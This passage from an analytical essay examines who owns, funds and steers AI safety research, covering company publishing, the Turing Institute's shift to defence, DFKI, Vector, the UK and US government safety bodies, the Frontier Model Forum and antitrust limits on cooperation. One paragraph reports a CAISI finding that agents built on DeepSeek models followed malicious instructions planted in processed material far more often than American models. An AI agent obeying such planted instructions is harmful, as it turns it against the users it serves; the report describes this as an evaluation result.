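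Companies may also influence what others study. Their papers received 78 citations on average, compared with 22 for university papers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The true gap is probably larger, since the data left out the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions. But researchers often cite a company's paper because they used its model, which doesn't mean they adopted its priorities.

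### Do companies always prefer the near term?

Strauss and colleagues think commercial interest and a belief that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe led companies to concentrate on alignment and testing. They regard that belief as speculative. If it did influence the companies, they were spending on a distant danger while neglecting harms that had already reached the courts. The AEC did something similar when it put the breeder reactor ahead of research on emergency cooling. Concern about the distant future can come from an organisation's leaders or scientists even when the market doesn't reward it.

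However, research done before release can be short-term. Training a chatbot to follow instructions counts as alignment, and a company can use the result in its next product within months. Testing a model before its launch has an even shorter horizon. A study of how ten years of talking to chatbots affects people would count as research on products in use, yet it would take as long as the studies of chip workers' health that SEMATECH never did. Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by topic, not by when anyone could use the results, so their counts can't show how far ahead a company was planning.

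Commercial interest explains much of the pattern without any assumption about horizons. Better alignment makes a product more useful, and testing before release lets a company fix faults before customers find them. Evidence that a product in use causes harm can help people who are suing the company. This fits the earlier model, in which members oppose even free research if it might expose them to liability. But a liability motive should also have discouraged companies from publishing on false statements and coding errors, topics on which they published relatively more than universities. Companies seem to accept some legal risk when the research also improves the product.

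### What the counts leave out

None of these studies can fully show whether a sponsor changes what researchers do or finds researchers who already do what it wants. Suppose a university has 100 scientists, 20 of whom study a company's type of product. If the company funds 10 of those 20, all its sponsored projects will be about products, but the university will be doing the same research as before. If it instead persuades 10 other scientists to switch to products and funds them, its sponsored projects will look the same, but 30 scientists will now study products. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same scientists before and after they took the money.

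Counts of papers also leave out research that companies don't publish. AI companies revise their models in response to feedback from users and tests in which staff try to make the models misbehave, so some research on harms in use goes unpublished. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a press report suggesting that the company may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. If companies withhold research about their products first, their published work will shift towards other topics even if the research they do stays the same. The public benefits from the unpublished research only if the company acts on it. The counts also end in March 2025, so they leave out more than a year and a half of later research.

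A database can record who paid for a study without recording who chose it. A count by sponsor would list the Health Effects Institute's core studies as half industry-funded, although car makers cannot choose them. Studies of trustees record who held a seat but not what the board decided. At an AI company the owner, funder and manager are the same organisation, so comparing its papers with a university's can't show which of these roles matters. Cases where only one role changed are more informative, such as the AEC's 1973 reorganisation, in which safety research got more money while the owner and funder stayed the same.

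## Who governs AI research institutes and AI safety bodies

Outside the AI companies, AI research often has separate owners, funders and managers. Among the main bodies, the Alan Turing Institute in London, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the Vector Institute in Toronto are mixed research institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belong to their governments. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to companies that build the most capable models.

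| Body | Owner | Board seats | Funding | Who selects projects | Main safety work | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Institute | A charity whose members are a state funder and five universities | One nominee per member and at least as many independents | State grant, defence partnership, other partners | Managers, within a strategy that the board sets and the funder reviews | Cyber-defence and AI security | Mostly a few years |
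| DFKI | A non-profit company with industrial and university shareholders | Shareholders and public authorities | Public projects and company contracts | Its scientists propose, ministries and clients choose | Testing and certifying AI | Length of a project |
| Vector Institute | An independent non-profit company | People from business and universities | Federal and Ontario governments, company sponsors | Academics, and sponsors for applied work | Comparing and testing models | Mixed |
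| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | No member board; answers to ministers | Taxpayers, with partners adding to some grants | Its staff, with outside advisers on grants | Testing models, alignment grants | Months for tests, years for grants |
| CAISI | US government | None for consortium members | Congress | Government managers | Testing models for security risks | Mostly months |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Member companies | Members, plus philanthropists for its safety fund | Members and staff | Shared safety practices, grants for testing methods | Mostly a year or two |

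The table leaves out publication and the power to withdraw money. The second of these mattered most at the Turing Institute.

### The Turing Institute's turn to defence

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, founded the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 with Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London. The founders' agreement gave every board member a veto and involved the board in operational decisions. In EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), an independent panel found that the vetoes had made some decisions slow and difficult. By then the founding universities had stopped paying core funding but still had the control rights they had gained through their first contributions.

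The panel blamed the institute's short planning horizon on its funder, EPSRC, which had been paying the core grant one year at a time. The institute therefore could not start a multi-year programme without significant risk. The panel wanted a settlement of at least five years and £15 million a year. Its four conditions were new governance, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. It also supported the institute's choice of three "grand challenges" in defence, the environment and health.

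The institute got most of what the panel had asked for. The Chancellor announced £100 million over five years, which UKRI, EPSRC's parent agency, linked to the same three subjects in its *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The members also rewrote the constitution in February 2024. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), each member can still put forward candidates for one seat, but the board makes the appointment. There must be at least as many independent trustees as members' nominees, and an independent chair has the casting vote. Kedar Pandya, an EPSRC director, advises the board without being a trustee, much as DARPA did at SEMATECH.

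Defence already provided a large part of the budget. The institute received £49.0 million in the year to March 2025, including £20.3 million from EPSRC and £14.4 million through a subsidiary that receives the income from the defence and security partnership. The institute spent £9.2 million more than it received and covered the difference from reserves.

That year managers reviewed more than 100 projects and closed, spun out or completed 78 that didn't fit the new strategy. Jean Innes, the chief executive, wrote that the decisions did not reflect on the quality of the work. The 78 include finished projects as well as cancelled ones, and the figure doesn't show how many were about safety. The cuts followed from the strategy and from EPSRC's conditions, not from the government's later demand for a shift to defence.

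That demand came in July 2025, about sixteen months after the five-year award. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told the institute to reform further and prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that Britain controls. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reports that Kyle also wanted the reforms to reduce the institute's dependence on government funding from 2026-27. Prioritising defence makes that harder, because the main customers for defence research are public bodies.

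Employees had alleged that Kyle threatened to withdraw the funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). In August the institute's leaders agreed to do more defence work and to strengthen board-level ties with the security services and the military. They would continue health and environmental work where it could support the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders, so a long study in either field would now need a willing sponsor.

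The change was hard on the staff. About 50 of more than 400 employees had learned that their jobs were at risk, and staff sent a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission. Two long-standing professors and a recently appointed chief technology officer had already left (Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*). Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. The staff who complained told the BBC that the rest of the £100 million was still at risk (BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*).

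Kyle lost the post in a cabinet reshuffle the same month, which put the institute's direction in doubt, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. The reshuffle did not change the policy. Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament on 18 September that the government was still working to deliver the letter's vision, though he said the letter proposed changes rather than demanded them (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)).

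UKRI's next independent review, in April 2026, went further than Kyle had. It found strong science but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* lists recommendations including a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The review also recommended bringing back external scientific advice, which suggests that outside scientists had lost their say while the programme was changing. The institute had until September to produce a plan. On 30 November 2026, a review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).

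The 2023 and 2026 panels advised the same funder, but the 2023 panel supported three broad challenges and the 2026 panel wanted one mission. They differed partly because the later panel had to judge how well the institute fitted national needs, which the government had redefined since 2023. A good review therefore gives an institute little protection when government aims change, and a five-year grant gave little here too.

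The effect on safety research is mixed. One of the institute's newer tools, Smoke and Mirrors, imitates the control system of a power grid or water plant to expose what malicious software was built to do. Another new project is developing standard tests for AI systems that defend such infrastructure. The institute is also a founding member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a public-private partnership. All of this is safety research, and most of it has an obvious near-term user. Much of the institute's other work applies AI to other problems, such as modelling the weather and making digital copies of patients' hearts. This work may save lives, but it is not research on harm from AI.

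Research on fairness and ethics probably lost ground. In 2023 the panel praised the institute's work on verifying that AI models are fair, but found it unclear how its ethics work would fit into the new programmes. The BBC reported that the institute had moved towards responsible AI when the government wanted something else. The accounts don't divide spending by subject, so we can't measure any loss. The clearest recent sign of the institute's priorities is an October 2026 job advertisement for a senior scientist in "sovereign language modelling". The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* lists its mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. Health, one of the three grand challenges, is missing, though a job advertisement may not cover the institute's whole strategy.

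### DFKI and the Vector Institute

DFKI, founded in 1988, is closer to an ordinary company. It is a non-profit limited company whose shareholders have included Google, Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom and Volkswagen as well as German universities. Shareholders take no profit, but they get a close view of the research, early contact with DFKI's scientists and a say in general policy.

Shareholders' votes seem to affect DFKI's research less than ministries' calls for proposals. DFKI has traditionally had little base funding compared with Fraunhofer, so its research groups depend on winning public projects and company contracts, each with its own specification. An industrial shareholder could more easily buy a particular study than persuade the supervisory board to order it. The German government's aims therefore reach DFKI quickly through public projects. The government's 2025 technology strategy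 set a target of generating a tenth of the country's economic output with the help of AI by 2030, a goal about adoption and productivity.

DFKI lists trustworthy AI among its priorities, and its CERTAIN centre works on ways to verify and certify AI systems. Like Fraunhofer's AI institutes, it has a natural market for this work, since companies must show that their products meet European rules. DFKI has also done performance research, helping to build the Teuken language model. Its scientific advisers assess the scientific quality of its projects, not whether they give enough attention to risks to the public.

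The Vector Institute, founded in 2017, has no shareholders. Ontario promised C$50 million, more than 30 companies pledged about C$80 million over ten years, and the federal government contributed through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that runs the national AI strategy. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, became its chief scientific adviser, and a former chief executive of TD Bank chaired the board.

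Most Vector researchers are university professors, who choose their own subjects. Sponsors get access to students, training and joint applied projects. This division resembles the one Aghion and colleagues recommend, and it reserves nothing for safety research.

The federal government pushed Vector towards near-term work. In 2022, the second phase of its AI strategy offered up to C$60 million to Vector and its sister institutes in Montreal and Edmonton to turn research into commercial products. The government funded safety separately, creating the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR runs part of the institute's research programme. Researchers at Vector can compete for this money, but Vector's board does not allocate it.

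In 2025 Vector published a comparison of 11 leading models on 16 tests, and released the code so that others could check the results. This is useful safety work that a sponsor can also use immediately to choose a model for its bank or shop. The same year Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. Most of Vector's public money was already meant for economic growth, so the government did not need to send it a letter like Kyle's.

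### Government safety bodies

A state body has one owner and no member board, so a change in government aims can affect it faster than it would affect a body with a member board. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025.

In February 2025, five months before he wrote to the Turing Institute, Kyle turned the UK's AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons and criminal misuse, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle could make these changes by announcement because the institute had no statute of its own setting out its duties.

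The institute's grants moved in the same direction. Its first scheme, from 2024, was for "systemic" safety, meaning the effect of AI on society and on services such as finance and health care. It gave about 20 projects up to £200,000 each. A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, followed in July 2025 with £15 million. By early 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen about 60 projects in its first round.

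The Alignment Project is some of the clearest evidence that a government can fund speculative safety research. Its agenda includes questions from cryptography, complexity theory and game theory, such as how a weaker judge could check the work of a more capable system. Few companies would buy answers to these questions, but several have contributed to the project, including Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK AI Security Institute manages the selection with outside advisers, so the companies don't choose individual studies.

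This arrangement looks like the Health Effects Institute's, but that institute's sponsors have opposing interests, while AI companies and the British government both want alignment research to succeed. The scheme's funders are therefore unlikely to be very hostile to it, and it has not yet faced a test like the Health Effects Institute's re-analysis of the Six Cities study.

The institute's tests of new models are more exposed to company influence. It has relied on developers for access before release, and a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. The tests also last only weeks or months, because results are less useful after the launch.

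The institute has stayed close to the centre of government. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until September 2026, when she stepped back from both jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. These close ties help the institute's findings reach ministers and probably helped it keep its budget, but they also make it harder for staff to pursue subjects that ministers have ruled out.

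The US body changed more abruptly. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to test AI systems for national security risks, assess foreign models and resist what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

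One of CAISI's first large reports, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. That safety finding is useful to anyone choosing a model. The report also compared the models' abilities and costs, which served the aim of promoting American products. The report fits CAISI's stated priorities well, but those priorities now include winning a commercial contest.

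More than 290 companies, universities and civil society groups joined the consortium that NIST formed in 2024 to support the institute. Members sign a cooperative research agreement like those of the national laboratories. They can:

- join working groups;
- lend staff, data, models and equipment;
- comment on draft guidance.

Members have no vote on the government's research agenda or budget, and they can't decide which models the government tests or stop it from publishing guidance. The government can't make a member contribute a model. A large developer still has more influence than a small charity, because it owns the systems that the others want to examine.

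Members also could not keep the consortium to its original purpose. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent them a revised agreement that removed AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills it expected of members, and requested work on reducing "ideological bias" and on economic competitiveness instead. They could only sign or leave, whereas SEMATECH's members could have voted against such a change.

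### What the national laboratories do with AI companies

The US national laboratories have worked with AI companies on both safety and performance. In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos agreed to study whether an AI model could help people carry out laboratory tasks in biology. Such help could also reach someone making a weapon. Experts from the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, tested whether Anthropic's models would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The agency and Anthropic then developed a classifier that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. In an early test on artificial conversations, it caught about 95 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms.

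Anthropic lacked the NNSA's classified knowledge and the NNSA lacked Anthropic's models, so neither could easily have built the classifier alone. Besley and Ghatak's argument for joint control applies to cases like this, where both parties' contributions are essential. The classifier had an immediate use, and Anthropic put it into service.

The larger agreements aim to increase the laboratories' scientific output. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer, where scientists from all three weapons laboratories could use it. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations that December, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. A laboratory that relies on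 a model needs to know when it is wrong, so research on failures of AI in science may well follow, although the mission's headline target is for output.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its safety fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Representatives of the member companies sit on its board. The forum resembles SEMATECH, the semiconductor industry consortium, but the US government paid half of SEMATECH's budget, which gave Congress power over it and public auditors a reason to examine it. Without government funding, the forum is not subject to the same legislative power, and public auditors don't have the same reason to examine it.

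The forum's founders said they wanted to advance safety research, identify good practices and share knowledge with governments and academics. Its reports have focused on the risks that members' own safety policies cover, mainly biological weapons, cyber-attacks and AI systems that act on their own. In 2025 members agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats. A flaw that lets users bypass one company's safeguards often works on another's, so the spillovers are large and the companies lose little by telling each other. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's theory predicts that rivals will gain from cooperating on this kind of knowledge.

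Members have less reason to use the forum to study harms their products cause when working as designed, such as users' emotional dependence on chatbots. All the members sell such products, so they would all have the same reason to vote against studying these harms.

The forum's AI Safety Fund supports outside researchers. In October 2023, the four founding companies and several philanthropists, including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, committed more than $10 million to it. The fund's first aim was to find better ways to test models for dangerous abilities. Its grants have stayed within that narrow aim, going to biosecurity, cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents. The projects are short because a test for today's agents may be out of date in a year.

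The Meridian Institute, a non-profit that specialises in mediation, ran the fund at first, which put some distance between the companies and the grants. When Meridian closed in 2025, the forum took over the management. Members do not necessarily choose the grantees now, but the change removed an outside administrator that could have objected if they tried to. The sums are also tiny by the members' standards. If the fund had spent its first $10 million evenly over three years, and the four founders had supplied all of it in equal shares, each would have paid less than $1 million a year.

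### What the companies' own overseers can decide

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has owned about a quarter of OpenAI's business since October 2025 and can appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, but it has no comparable published right to order a study or set a research budget. This matters because nobody outside OpenAI's management had the power to enforce an earlier promise about research. In 2023 the company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of much more capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that it had struggled to get enough computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The foundation can do more for safety research outside OpenAI, since it has promised $25 billion for health and for making society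 more resilient to AI.

Anthropic gives a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect a majority of the board, so it can indirectly replace a chief executive who neglects safety research, but it can't choose projects or divide the budget. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Both companies' overseers therefore have the most influence in a crisis, when they can dismiss someone or block something, and the least over the yearly division of staff and computing power, which decides whether a ten-year line of research survives.

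### May rivals cooperate on safety?

No company wants to be the only one spending a month on extra safety tests while its rivals release new models. An agreement among them would remove that concern, but US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

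Both had a point, because antitrust law is much more lenient toward joint research than toward joint restraint. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress passed to help American industry compete with Japan, gives research consortia two kinds of protection. Courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, instead of condemning it automatically. And if the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them over the notified activity can recover only actual damages, plus interest and costs, rather than the usual triple damages.

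This protection is partial, since the partners can still lose in court, and it is limited to research. The act does not cover exchanges of information on prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't need, or most agreements that restrict what members do in their own laboratories. It would easily cover a joint project on how models deceive their users, but probably not a pact to delay training the next model, because the whole purpose of the pact would be to restrict the members' own research.

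A 1969 antitrust case gives reason for caution about joint research between competitors. The Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a research and patent-sharing agreement, which they had presented as cooperation for the public's benefit, to slow down the introduction of pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial and had to give up the agreement. AI companies could likewise agree on a low standard of testing and call it best practice, and users would have no rival offering a better one.

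If AI companies agreed to slow down together, arguing that competition is dangerous would not help them much in court. In 1978 a society of engineers made that argument to the Supreme Court to defend its ban on members bidding against each other on price, which it said could lead to cheap work that endangered the public. The Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If judges follow that reasoning, only Congress can allow AI companies to make such an agreement, however great the risk they are trying to reduce.

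On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually made an agreement. Similar public statements can be evidence of one, but rivals may hold the same opinion, and asking the government to change the law is normally protected. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, since company lawyers may advise against meetings whose notes could end up in court.

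In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission provided a model for such guidance in 2014, when they said companies could usually share information about cyber-attacks without breaking antitrust law. A similar statement would cover much of what the Frontier Model Forum already does, including its exchange of information about threats.

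Agreements to slow down would need stronger legal protection. The Defense Production Act already lets the US government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies, attend their meetings and give them a defence against antitrust suits. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. If it were used for AI, a government agency would attend the meetings where rivals discussed what to research and when to stop, and could end the agreement if its own aims changed.
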